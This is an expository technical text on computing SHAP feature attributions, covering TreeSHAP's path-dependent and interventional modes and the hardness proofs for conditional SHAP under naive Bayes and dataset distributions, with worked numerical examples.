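The data and the function are symmetric in the two features, and both value functions give them equal scores. TreeSHAP gives a higher score to whichever feature is at the root. It returns the correct conditional value when the known feature is at the root, but the interventional value when the known feature is below it. If the features were independent, the error would disappear.

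### One function, two explanations

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the walk estimates neither conditional nor interventional values, however many rows the tree is trained on. In the paper's example, two features lie between −1 and 1. The output is 2.03 if X₂ is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if X₁ is negative and 2 if X₁ is positive. Two trees, one testing X₂ first and the other testing X₁ first, give this same output for every input.

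Both features are negative in 33% of the data, only X₁ in 27%, only X₂ in 1%, and neither in 39%. For an input where only X₁ is negative, the prediction is 1, against an average of 1.74. The path-dependent scores are −0.490 for X₁ and −0.250 for X₂ when X₂ is at the root, and −0.287 and −0.453 when X₁ is at the root. The interventional scores are −0.395 for X₁ and −0.345 for X₂ in both trees.

The two trees score almost equally on the usual criteria for choosing a split, so training could produce either one. Filom and colleagues, who work at a financial company, point out that US lenders must tell rejected applicants which factors counted most. If the output were a credit score, then for 27% of applicants the main reason would be X₁ with one tree and X₂ with the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) has a more extreme pair of trees that compute the same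 function, where the path-dependent score of one feature is positive for one tree and negative for the other.

### The two modes of the software

The algorithm described so far is now called path-dependent TreeSHAP. The 2019 paper added a second algorithm, Independent Tree SHAP, which most people now call interventional TreeSHAP. It replaces the stored row counts with a background dataset of R rows, usually a sample of the training data. It computes baseline SHAP with each background row z as the reference input, then averages the scores over the rows.

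To do this for one row, the algorithm sends x and z down the tree together. Where both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they part, it explores both, noting that one branch requires the tested feature to be in S and the other requires it to be outside. A coalition reaches a leaf only if it meets all the requirements on the path. If V features have a requirement and U of them must be in S, a leaf with value c adds

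$$c\,\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}\quad\text{or}\quad -c\,\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}$$

to the score of each feature that must be in S or outside S, respectively.

In the disease example, take one background patient of each kind. If the background patient has neither symptom, reaching the leaf with value 80 requires both features, so fever and cough each score 40. If the background patient has only a cough, fever scores 80. The other two background patients have a fever, so fever scores 0 for both. Fever's average score is (40 + 80 + 0 + 0)/4 = 30, the same as before.

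| | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | Training row counts in the tree | Background dataset |
| Steps for one prediction | Grow like TLD² | Grow like TLR |
| Two trees with the same function | Scores can differ | Same scores |
| Dependent features | Neither conditional nor interventional SHAP in general | Exact interventional SHAP for the background rows |

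The interventional mode is exact for the background rows, but these are only a sample from the population. The variance of the sampling error is proportional to 1/R, while the running time grows with R. The experiments in the 2019 paper used 200 rows. According to Filom and colleagues, the software's documentation recommended between 100 and 1,000.

A setting called *feature_perturbation* selects the mode. The default was the path-dependent walk in 2019 and the interventional mode by the time of the 2023 paper. Readers therefore need to know the setting to tell which quantity a TreeSHAP score represents.

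The names add to the confusion. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classes TreeSHAP as a conditional method and lists the interventional mode separately. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), which proves in detail that the interventional mode is correct, calls the other mode "Conditional TreeSHAP". The path-dependent mode was designed to estimate conditional SHAP, but its scores are conditional SHAP only in special cases, such as when the features are independent.

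### Can the algorithm be repaired?

The obvious fix is to count only the training rows that match x_S. For the two identical features, this gives v({2}) = 1 and the correct score of 1/4 each. It takes one pass through the data for each coalition. But the branch weights now depend on the whole coalition, so a leaf's weight is no longer a product of one factor per feature, and TreeSHAP can't use the polynomial that made it fast.

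Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proposed a compromise called the Leaf estimator, which counts the rows whose known features fall within the ranges that define a leaf, even if the values differ from those of x. They trained a random forest on 10,000 rows with five features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7, and compared the estimates with accurate conditional scores on 1,000 new inputs. TreeSHAP's relative errors added up to 3.31 over the five features, an average of about two thirds of the true score per feature, while the Leaf estimator's added up to 0.90. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell behind the Leaf estimator as the correlation increased.

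This improvement makes the Leaf estimator slower than TreeSHAP. In the worst case, its running time doubles with each extra level of the tree, which is tolerable for the depths of 10 or less common in practice. The Leaf estimator took 64 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions on a census dataset, compared with 3.3 seconds for TreeSHAP.

The Leaf estimator is also inexact. A tree that tests only X₁ has leaves that cover every value of X₂, so knowing X₂ rules out no rows, and the two identical features again get scores of 1/2 and 0.

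These attempts left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could compute exact conditional scores for trees when the features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that none can if the distribution is the empirical distribution of a dataset, unless P = NP. But for interventional SHAP, Marzouk and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms in 2025 that work even when the features follow a hidden Markov model.

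## 2020: naive Bayes distributions make one-feature models hard

Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that conditional SHAP is hard to compute even when all dependence between features runs through one parent feature, as in a naive Bayes distribution. Their proof uses a model that only returns the value of that parent. A decision tree with a single split can represent this model, so the proof also covers decision trees.

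### The theorem

Let X₀, …, Xₙ be binary features, with X₀ the parent of the others in a naive Bayes distribution. The model is f(x) = x₀, and the input to explain is (1, …, 1). Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide, given such a distribution and a number t, whether the conditional SHAP score of X₀ is greater than t.

Every coalition that contains X₀ has the value 1. For a coalition S of children only, v(S) is the probability that X₀ = 1 given that the children in S equal 1. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that X₀ = 1 divided by the probability that X₀ = 0:

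$$\text{odds}(S)=\frac{P(X_0=1)}{P(X_0=0)}\prod_{i\in S}r_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{P(X_i=1\mid X_0=1)}{P(X_i=1\mid X_0=0)}.$$

The ratio rᵢ measures how strongly X₁ = 1, or whichever child i stands for, points to X₀ = 1. Children outside S contribute nothing, because the probabilities of their values add up to 1 whatever X₀ is. Since v(S) = odds(S)/(1 + odds(S)), taking logarithms gives

$$v(S)=\sigma\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr),\qquad w_0=\ln\frac{P(X_0=1)}{P(X_0=0)},\quad w_i=\ln r_i,$$

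where σ is again the function used in logistic regression. When X₀ joins S, the value rises from v(S) to 1, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so

$$\phi_0=1-\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\;\sigma\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr).$$

To compute the score, one has to add up a logistic function over every subset of the weights.

### A parent with two children

Suppose P(X₀ = 1) = 1/2. Child X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.8 if X₀ = 1 and 0.4 if X₀ = 0, so r₁ = 2. For X₂ the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so r₂ = 3.

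| Children in S | Odds | v(S) | Increase when X₀ joins | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| X₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X₂ | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 6 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1/3 |

The score of X₀ is 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/24 + 1/21 = 157/504, or about 0.312. The same table gives 37/504 for X₁ and 58/504 for X₂, although the model uses neither feature. The three scores add up to 252/504 = 1/2, which is the prediction, 1, minus the average prediction, 1/2.

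An unknown child is different from a child known to be 0. If X₁ = 1 and X₂ is unknown, the odds of X₀ = 1 are 2. If X₂ is also known to be 0, this is evidence against X₀ = 1, and the odds fall to 2 × 0.1/0.7 = 2/7.

A third child that equals 1 with probability 0.5 if X₀ = 1 and 0.1 if X₀ = 0 has r₃ = 5. Adding it keeps the four old odds and creates four new ones, each 5 times an old one: 5, 10, 15 and 30. The coalitions of children now have eight different values, and the score of X₀ is 100,943/458,304, or about 0.220. With two children, the denominator was 504.

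The number of values can double with each added child. If the ratios are different prime numbers, no two coalitions have the same odds, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. With the first 30 primes (2 to 113) as ratios, a distribution described by 61 probabilities produces 1,073,741,824 different coalition values. If all children instead have the same ratio, v(S) depends only on the size of S, and 30 children produce only 31 values.

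### Why the sum does not collapse

The product identity for sums over subsets still holds for the odds, which add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = (1 + 2)(1 + 3) in the example. It does not hold for the probabilities odds/(1 + odds), which the Shapley sum uses. When the features are independent, every ratio is 1, so v(S) is the same for all coalitions of children and the sum is easy to compute.

A series can sometimes get around this. If the odds are greater than 1, then

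$$1-v(S)=\frac{1}{1+\text{odds}(S)}=\frac{1}{\text{odds}(S)}-\frac{1}{\text{odds}(S)^2}+\frac{1}{\text{odds}(S)^3}-\dots$$

Each term is a product with one factor per member of S, so the product identity gives its sum over all coalitions of a given size. If every coalition has odds of at least 2, 20 terms give the score to within one millionth, even with hundreds of children. The series fails when some coalitions have odds below 1 and others above 1. The hard cases that Van den Broeck and colleagues construct are of this kind.

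### The reduction from number partitioning

Like the proof for logistic regression under independence, this one starts from number partitioning, with a list k₁, …, kₙ that has the total 2c. Van den Broeck and colleagues give the parent one child per number and choose the probabilities so that

$$\frac{P(X_0=1)}{P(X_0=0)}=e^{-m/2-mc},\qquad r_i=e^{mk_i},$$

for a sufficiently large number m. A coalition S of children then has the value

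$$v(S)=\sigma\Bigl(m\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}k_i-c-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is almost 1 if the numbers in S add up to more than c, and almost 0 if they add up to c or less. X₀ = 1 is extremely unlikely before any child is known, and becomes likely only when the known children provide enough evidence.

Next, pair each coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other children. The two have the same Shapley weight, because |S|!(n − |S|)! does not change when |S| and n − |S| trade places. If the split is unequal, one of the two sums is greater than c and the other is smaller, so the values are close to 1 and 0 and average about 1/2. If the split is equal, both values are close to 0. Writing a(S) for the Shapley weight, we get

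$$\phi_0\approx\frac12+\frac12\sum_{S\text{ sums to }c}a(S).$$

Without an equal split, the score is therefore about 1/2. An equal split raises it by at least ε, the smallest Shapley weight, because both halves of the split appear in the sum. The threshold ½(1 + ε) lies midway between the two cases. For a large enough m, the approximation errors are too small to move the score across the threshold, so deciding whether the score exceeds the threshold solves number partitioning.

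The list 3, 5, 8 gives c = 8, and m = 10 is large enough. The smallest Shapley weight with three children is 1/12, so the threshold is 13/24 ≈ 0.542. The list 3, 5, 10, which has no equal split, gives c = 9, and the other settings are the same.

| Numbers in S | v(S) for 3, 5, 8 | v(S) for 3, 5, 10 | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1/4 |
| the first | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1/12 |
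| the second | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1/12 |
| the third | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1/12 |
| first and second | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1/12 |
| first and third | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1/12 |
| second and third | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1/12 |
| all three | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1/4 |
| Score of X₀ | 0.582 | 0.501 | |

The values in the column for 3, 5, 8 are the outputs of the logistic regression with weights 30, 50 and 80 used in the proof for independent features. The logistic function was the model in that proof, but here the model just returns X₀ and the logistic function comes from Bayes' rule.

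m does not need to be very large. For 100 numbers, the smallest Shapley weight is about 10⁻³¹, and m = 145 is enough. As with logistic regression, the proof concerns very precise answers, here to about 31 decimal places. But sampling gives rough answers quickly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, averaging v(S) over about 18,500 random coalitions keeps the error below 0.01 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of children.

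### How the probabilities are written

Number partitioning is hard only if the numbers have very many digits. For 100 numbers of at most 1,000, no sum exceeds 100,000, so an algorithm can quickly solve the problem by tabulating every reachable sum. The reduction therefore has to work for long numbers, and it turns each number k into a ratio of e^{mk}. If k has 30 digits and m = 145, writing this ratio as an ordinary fraction would take more than 10³⁰ digits.

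The proof for logistic regression avoids this problem because the model's weights are the numbers themselves, multiplied by m. A naive Bayes distribution stores probabilities, whose logarithms are the weights, so the reduction is polynomial only if the distribution can be given as logarithms or exponents, as is common in software that handles very small probabilities. Van den Broeck and colleagues assume that all parameters are rational numbers but do not discuss how long they may be. Using powers of 2 instead of e would make the ratios rational, but the fractions would be just as long.

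This argument does not prove hardness when the probabilities are written as ordinary fractions, and it does not give a fast algorithm for that case either. The same researchers' hardness proof for datasets does not have this gap because it needs only a table of zeros and ones.

### NP-hard or #P-hard?

Later papers disagree about what the theorem says. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) describes SHAP for decision trees as #P-hard under both naive Bayes and empirical distributions. *Beyond Shapley* calls the naive Bayes case #P-hard even for trivial models and cites the 2022 journal version of the original paper. Marzouk and colleagues call the naive Bayes case NP-hard.

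In the journal version, Van den Broeck and colleagues moved the proof from the appendix to the main text but still claimed only that the threshold question is NP-hard. Computing the score is then NP-hard too. Their #P-hardness theorems instead cover models such as logistic regression under independence, and distributions given by a dataset.

With one change, however, the same reduction does show that computing the score is #P-hard, provided that exponents are allowed. The score contains the total Shapley weight of all equal splits, and since this weight depends on the size of each coalition, the total does not directly reveal how many splits there are. The remedy is to make all equal splits the same size. Replace each number in the list with a pair, so that 3, 5, 8 becomes

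$$103,\;100;\quad 1005,\;1000;\quad 10008,\;10000.$$

These six numbers add up to 22,216, so each half must add up to 11,108. Because of the leading digits, each half must contain exactly one number from each pair, and the last digits must then add up to 8. The two solutions are 10008 + 100 + 1000 and 103 + 1005 + 10000, which correspond to the sets {8} and {3, 5} in the original list. Both contain three of the six numbers, and a coalition of three out of six children has the Shapley weight 1/140. If N sets add up to half the total, the score is therefore about ½ + N/280, so N can be calculated from the score. The same construction works for any list, with longer numbers for longer lists. Counting equal splits is #P-hard, so computing the score exactly is too.

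### Larger families inherit the hardness

If a family of distributions includes every naive Bayes distribution and can describe each one compactly, then a fast algorithm for the family would also solve the naive Bayes case. Van den Broeck and colleagues use this argument to extend the theorem to several families that people choose because their probabilities are easy to compute, and to some more general ones.

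A Bayesian network is a directed graph in which each feature has a probability distribution given its parents. Computing probabilities in such a network can be hard in general, but it is easy if the graph has small treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. A naive Bayes network is a tree, with edges only from the parent to each child, so its treewidth is 1, the lowest value for any graph with an edge. Since conditional SHAP is hard even for naive Bayes distributions, limiting the treewidth doesn't make it tractable. This hardness doesn't arise for a Markov chain, which also has treewidth 1, because P(x_S) splits into factors that each involve only two neighbouring known features.

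Markov networks and factor graphs describe a distribution as a product of functions that each depend on a few features. A naive Bayes distribution is such a product, with one function f(X₀, Xᵢ) for each child Xᵢ, so the theorem also applies to Markov networks and factor graphs.

Probabilistic circuits compute probabilities with a network of additions and multiplications. A circuit is decomposable if every multiplication combines functions of separate sets of features. To get the probability of a partial input, one replaces the functions of the missing features with 1 and evaluates the circuit once. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) describes how to build such a circuit for a naive Bayes distribution in polynomial time. The circuit adds two products, one for each value of the parent, and each product has one factor per feature. Conditional SHAP is therefore also hard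 for decomposable circuits, even though a single pass gives the probability of any one coalition's feature values.

Any class of models that contains one depending only on X₀ is also hard to explain. If a model outputs c₀ when X₀ = 0 and c₁ when X₀ = 1, its scores are c₁ − c₀ times those of the model that returns X₀. For example, a logistic regression with a weight of 1 on X₀ and zeros elsewhere outputs 0.5 when X₀ = 0 and about 0.731 when X₀ = 1, so in the example with two children the score of X₀ is 0.231 × 157/504 ≈ 0.072. Linear regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks can also represent a model that depends only on X₀. According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, the theorem "ruins any hope of achieving tractability by restricting the function".

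### When the model returns a leaf

Van den Broeck and colleagues next consider a model that returns a leaf, a variable with no children in the network. This tests whether the difficulty depends on the model returning the parent, which influences all the other features.

They add two variables to the hard naive Bayes network, forming the chain X₀ → Xₙ₊₁ → Xₙ₊₂, where both new variables are exact copies of X₀. X₀ and Xₙ₊₁ are unobserved, meaning they belong to the distribution but are not inputs of the model and receive no scores. The observed features are X₁ to Xₙ and the leaf Xₙ₊₂, and the model returns the value of Xₙ₊₂.

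The leaf always equals X₀, so it has the same joint distribution with X₁, …, Xₙ as X₀ had. The coalition values and feature scores therefore stay the same, and the threshold question remains NP-hard. In the example with two children, the leaf would get the score 157/504.

This version also covers Marzouk and colleagues' definition of naive Bayes, in which the parent is unobserved, because it needs only one copy of the parent, and that copy is just another child. The observed features then follow a mixture of two distributions, each with independent features. Under either one alone, every feature except the leaf would have a score of zero, and computing the leaf's score would take one subtraction.

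### Easy inference, hard SHAP

Under independence, SHAP scores are as easy to compute as the average prediction, but this is not true under naive Bayes distributions. For the model that returns X₀, the average prediction is P(X₀ = 1), which is part of the distribution's description, and v(S) can be computed in a single pass through the children in S. Yet the SHAP scores are NP-hard to compute.

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) had already studied how hard it is to compute a single expected prediction when some features are missing, in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*. They point out that if the features follow a general graphical model, this is #P-hard even for a one-feature model, because computing the probability of one feature is #P-hard. That probability is easy to compute under naive Bayes, but they prove that computing the expected prediction of a logistic regression over a naive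 Bayes distribution is NP-hard, although the model's predictions and the distribution's probabilities both take linear time to compute.

They avoid this by choosing a distribution that suits the model. For any logistic regression, infinitely many naive Bayes distributions, each with an unobserved class as the parent, give a class probability equal to the model's output when all the features are known. They pick the one that best fits the data. The expected prediction for a partial input is then the probability of the class given the known features, which can be computed in linear time. On five datasets, this method made better predictions with missing features than standard methods of filling them in.

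For conditional SHAP, however, this distribution makes only the individual coalition values easy to compute. The value of a coalition is again σ(w₀ + Σwᵢ), and each score still sums differences between such values over all subsets of the other features. The leaf version of the theorem shows that such a sum can be hard to compute.

A different value function can remove the problem. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) computes exact Shapley values in linear time for a model that predicts a class from features that are independent given the class. It uses a new definition of the value function, so it does not contradict the theorem. For example, if v(S) is the log odds w₀ + Σwᵢ, without the logistic function, then child i adds wᵢ to every coalition it joins, so its score is wᵢ. When the class is unobserved and has the two children from the example,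 their scores are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. These scores measure the evidence each feature provides for the class, whereas conditional SHAP measures changes in the probability of the class.

Conditional SHAP can also become tractable if the order of the features is restricted. Only the coalitions without X₀ involve the logistic sum. If X₀ always comes first, each child is added to a coalition that already contains X₀, and the children are independent given X₀.

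## 2020: using a dataset as the distribution is also hard

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in the same paper that computing Shapley explanations exactly is also hard when the distribution is a dataset. A dataset with m rows gives positive probability to at most m inputs, however many features there are, while a naive Bayes distribution with 30 children can give it to more than two billion. One pass over the rows is enough to find the average output of any model, and one pass over the matching rows gives any conditional average. The number of possible inputs therefore can't be the only reason naive Bayes is hard.

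### Four rows and three features

Suppose a dataset has the rows 111, 011, 010 and 100, the model returns X₁, and the input is 111. The value of a coalition S is then the share of rows with X₁ = 1 among those that match the input on the features in S.

| Coalition | Matching rows | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 1/2 |
| {1} | 111, 100 | 1 |
| {2} | 111, 011, 010 | 1/3 |
| {3} | 111, 011 | 1/2 |
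| {1,2} | 111 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 111 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 111, 011 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 111 | 1 |

With the usual weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{19}{36},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac13\bigl(\tfrac13-\tfrac12\bigr)=-\tfrac1{18},\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac16\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\bigr)=\tfrac1{36}.$$

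The scores add up to 1/2, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 1/2. Feature 2 has a negative score because learning that X₂ = 1 rules out only the row 100, in which X₁ is 1. Learning that X₃ = 1 raises the average prediction only when X₂ is already known, because it then rules out the row 010.

The number of matching rows is easy to add up over all coalitions, because each row can be counted separately. With feature 1 left out, a row that agrees with the input on both features 2 and 3 matches all four coalitions of those features, a row that agrees on one matches two, and a row that agrees on neither matches only the empty coalition. The four rows match 4, 4, 2 and 1 coalitions, which makes 11, the same total as the 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 matches in the table. But conditional SHAP divides by the number of matching rows for each coalition, and the reciprocals 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and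 1/2 cannot be added up row by row in this way.

The denominator was also the obstacle under naive Bayes, where it could differ for every coalition. Over a dataset, it is a whole number from 1 to m if any row matches. The hard part is counting the coalitions that have each denominator.

### What the theorem covers

By the theorem, computing conditional SHAP scores over a dataset is #P-hard in the dataset's size for any class of models that contains, for each feature, a model depending on that feature alone. Linear regression, decision trees and neural networks all qualify. Marzouk and colleagues list the case as NP-hard, which is a weaker statement.

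The theorem also limits how hard the problem can get. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for any model, computing conditional SHAP over datasets is equivalent, under polynomial-time reductions, to a problem about logical formulas. Only the m rows can occur as inputs, so the model affects the scores only through its outputs on them. Once those outputs are known, a large neural network is no harder to explain than a model that returns X₁. Under independence, the difficulty depended on the model: computing the scores was easy for a decision tree but hard for a logistic regression.

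### A formula that counts matching rows

The formula has a true-or-false variable Uᵢ for each row i of the table and Vⱼ for each feature j. It contains the clause "Uᵢ or Vⱼ" whenever row i differs from the input at feature j. If the input is all ones, for example, there is one clause for each 0 in the table. The formula is true if every clause is true.

The rows 111, 011, 010 and 100 contain five zeros, so the formula is

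$$(U_2\lor V_1)\land(U_3\lor V_1)\land(U_3\lor V_3)\land(U_4\lor V_2)\land(U_4\lor V_3).$$

The formula's solutions can be counted one coalition at a time. Each coalition S corresponds to one setting of the V variables, in which Vⱼ is false for the features in S and true for the others. If row i has a 0 somewhere in S, Uᵢ must be true. If row i matches the input on all of S, Uᵢ can be true or false. S therefore accounts for 2 to the power ℓ(S) solutions, where ℓ(S) is the number of matching rows.

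The score of feature 1 involves only coalitions of the other features, so we set V₁ to true, which satisfies two of the five clauses.

| Features with V false | Rows whose U is free | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 111, 011, 010, 100 | 16 |
| {2} | 111, 011, 010 | 8 |
| {3} | 111, 011 | 4 |
| {2,3} | 111, 011 | 4 |

The formula therefore has 32 solutions out of 64 possible assignments. Every clause joins a row variable to a feature variable, and neither is negated. *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem* (2020) credits Provan and Ball with proving that counting solutions is #P-hard even for formulas of this restricted kind.

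### From solutions to scores

The number 32 alone does not determine the scores. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore use a weighted count, in which each solution has a factor y for every false U and a factor z for every false V. A free U then contributes 1 + y and a forced U contributes 1, so the total weight is

$$\sum_{S}z^{|S|}\,(1+y)^{\ell(S)}.$$

In the example this is (1 + y)⁴ + z(1 + y)³ + z(1 + y)² + z²(1 + y)². Each term records the size of a coalition and the number of rows that match it. For m rows and n features, this polynomial has at most (m + 1)(n + 1) coefficients, so its values at that many well-chosen points determine all of them. Here 5 × 3 = 15 points are enough.

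Dividing the total weight by (1 + y)ᵐ(1 + z)ⁿ gives the probability that the formula is true when all variables are independent, with each U false with probability y/(1 + y) and each V false with probability z/(1 + z). At y = z = 1, this probability is 32/64 = 1/2. This turns a question about dependent features into one about the average of a formula under independence. Van den Broeck and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising", since the two distributions are unrelated.

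The SHAP scores can be computed from the coefficients. SHAP scores are linear in the model, so we can compute them for a model that outputs 1 on a single row and 0 on the others, multiply them by the real model's output on that row, and sum over the rows. For a single row, the value of a coalition S is 1/ℓ(S) if the row matches the explained input on the features in S, and 0 otherwise.

For the row 111, the coefficients show one coalition of size 0 with four matching rows, two of size 1 with three and two matching rows, and one of size 2 with two. The values for each size add up to 1/4, 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, and 1/2. The row 100 also has X₁ = 1, but it disagrees with the input on features 2 and 3, so it adds 1/4 for the empty coalition and nothing else. The totals are then 1/2, 5/6 and 1/2. Every coalition has the value 1 once feature 1 has joined, so

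$$\phi_1=1-\Bigl(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\Bigr)=\tfrac{19}{36},$$

as before.

### Coalitions that no row matches

If the input is not in the dataset, some coalitions match no row, and computing the conditional expectation would require dividing by zero. Van den Broeck and colleagues follow a common convention and set v(S) = 0 for those coalitions.

This can produce strange scores. With the same four rows and the same model, take the input 101, for which the model also outputs 1. No row has X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 1, so the coalition {2,3} and the full coalition both have the value 0. The scores for the three features are 1/4, −1/4 and −1/2. They add up to −1/2 but should add up to 1/2, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the average. X₃ has the largest score in absolute value, although the model ignores it. Under this convention, the scores are sure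 to add up correctly only for inputs that occur in the dataset.

The convention matters for the proof too, because the published reduction from counting to SHAP explains an input that is not in the dataset.

### From scores to solutions

To show that computing SHAP over a dataset is at least as hard as counting, we start with any table of zeros and ones and set out to count the solutions of its formula. For each coalition size, we need to know how many coalitions match 0 rows, 1 row, 2 rows and so on.

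Van den Broeck and colleagues put r rows of ones on top of the table and add a feature X₀ that is 1 only in the top row. The model returns X₀, and the input is all ones. A coalition S of the original features now matches ℓ(S) + r rows, and X₀ is 1 in exactly one of them, so v(S) = 1/(ℓ(S) + r). When X₀ joins, the value rises to 1. The score is

$$\phi_0=1-\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell(S)+r}.$$

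This number combines coalitions of every size. To separate the sizes, the proof adds c columns of zeros. A coalition with a zero column matches no row, so by the convention its value is 0 with or without X₀, and it drops out of the sum. The weights of the remaining coalitions change to |S|!(n + c − |S|)!/(n + c + 1)!, and the leading 1 becomes 1/(c + 1). The paper leaves the leading term at 1, but this error doesn't affect the proof because the term is known in advance. Letting c run from 0 to n gives n + 1 linear equations, whose solution is the sum of 1/(ℓ(S) + r) over the coalitions of each size.

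Next, r runs from 1 to m + 1, which gives m + 1 equations for each coalition size. The unknowns are the numbers of coalitions of that size with 0, 1, …, m matching rows, and the coefficients are 1/(ℓ + r). Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that both systems have exactly one solution. The procedure computes (m + 1)(n + 1) scores, over datasets with at most 2m + 1 rows and 2n + 1 features.

The convention is unnecessary if we add copies of X₀ instead of columns of zeros. A coalition that contains a copy matches only the top row, so its value is already 1 and X₀ adds nothing to it. As before, these coalitions contribute nothing to the Shapley value of X₀, and the equations stay the same. The input is now the top row of the dataset, so the problem is #P-hard even when explaining a row of the training data.

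### Vertex covers as coalitions

One family of hard datasets is built from networks. Each node becomes a feature, and each edge becomes a row with zeros at the edge's two ends and ones elsewhere. An edge's row fails to match a coalition exactly when the coalition contains at least one end of the edge, so the coalitions that match no edge row are the vertex covers of the network.

For the graph with nodes a, b and c and edges a–b and b–c, adding a row of ones and the feature X₀ gives the rows 1111, 0001 and 0100, in the order X₀, a, b, c. The value of a coalition of nodes is 1 divided by one more than the number of edges that have no endpoint in the coalition. This is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/2 for a or c alone, and 1 for the five vertex covers. The score of X₀ is 1/4·2/3 + 1/12·1/2 + 1/12·1/2 = 1/4.

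Repeating each edge's row 1,000 times brings the values of coalitions that miss an edge close to 0 and raises the score to 0.4164. This is nearly 5/12, which is 1 minus the total Shapley weight of the five vertex covers. Computing the score therefore amounts to adding up the weights of all vertex covers. For a network with 100 nodes, the smallest Shapley weight is about 10⁻³¹, so recovering this total exactly from one score could require about 10³¹ copies of each row. The linear equations avoid such large datasets by combining the scores of many datasets of modest size.

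Counting vertex covers is the same as counting the solutions of a formula with one variable per node and a clause "A or B" for each edge A–B. *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem* also states that this counting problem is #P-hard.

### Few rows or few features

Exact computation is easy when the dataset has few features. For the California Housing data, going through every row for each of the 256 coalitions takes about 5.3 million checks.

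The problem is also easy when the dataset has few rows, even if it has thousands of features. For any set T of rows, let a be the number of features on which all of them agree with the input. Then 2ᵃ coalitions match every row in T. Some of these coalitions also match rows outside T, and inclusion–exclusion removes them by alternately subtracting and adding the counts for larger sets of rows.

In the four-row example, the rows 111 and 011 both agree with the input on features 2 and 3, so both match all 4 coalitions of these features. Two of these coalitions also match 010, one also matches 100, and one matches both. The number of coalitions that match 111 and 011 but no other row is therefore 4 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. They are {3} and {2,3}, as in the table of solutions. To count the coalitions of each size k, one replaces 2ᵃ with the number of ways to choose k of the a features.

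There are 2ᵐ sets of rows, so with 10 rows and 1,000 features the calculation uses 1,024 sets of rows instead of the 2⁹⁹⁹ coalitions in the Shapley formula. Using this method when m is smaller and enumerating coalitions directly when n is smaller makes the running time exponential only in the smaller of the two. A hard dataset must therefore have both many rows and many features.

When the numbers of rows and features grow together, there is probably no much faster method. *Fine-grained dichotomies for the Tutte plane and Boolean #CSP* (2016) studies the same counting problem in terms of independent sets, which are sets of nodes with no edges between them. If the rows and features are the nodes of a network, with an edge for every 0 in the table, the false variables of a solution form an independent set. #ETH is the conjecture that counting the solutions of certain logical formulas takes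 exponential time. If it is true, no algorithm can count these independent sets in subexponential time, even in networks with few edges. The reduction to SHAP only about doubles the numbers of rows and features, so the same limit applies to computing exact scores.

### What exact scores over a dataset would mean

Even a fast exact algorithm would not solve the practical problem, because the scores computed from a dataset can be far from those for the population it came from. Suppose 30 features are independent fair coin flips and the model returns X₁. For an input with X₁ = 1, the conditional scores under the true distribution are 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

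When the distribution is a sample of 10,000 rows that includes the input, a coalition of 14 features other than feature 1 matches each remaining row with probability 1/16,384, or 0.6 rows on average. For larger coalitions, the input is usually the only matching row, so v(S) is already 1 without feature 1. Averaged over random samples, the exact score of feature 1 over the dataset is about 0.22. The other 29 features, which carry no information about X₁, share the remaining 0.28.

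Continuous features make this worse, because two rows rarely have exactly the same value. For one of their estimators, Amoukou and colleagues therefore divided each continuous feature into ten ranges and counted the rows that fall into the same ranges as the input. Five features give 100,000 possible combinations of ranges, but their simulated dataset had 10,000 rows. They warn that estimates based on rare combinations vary a lot, and they developed the Leaf estimator partly for this reason.

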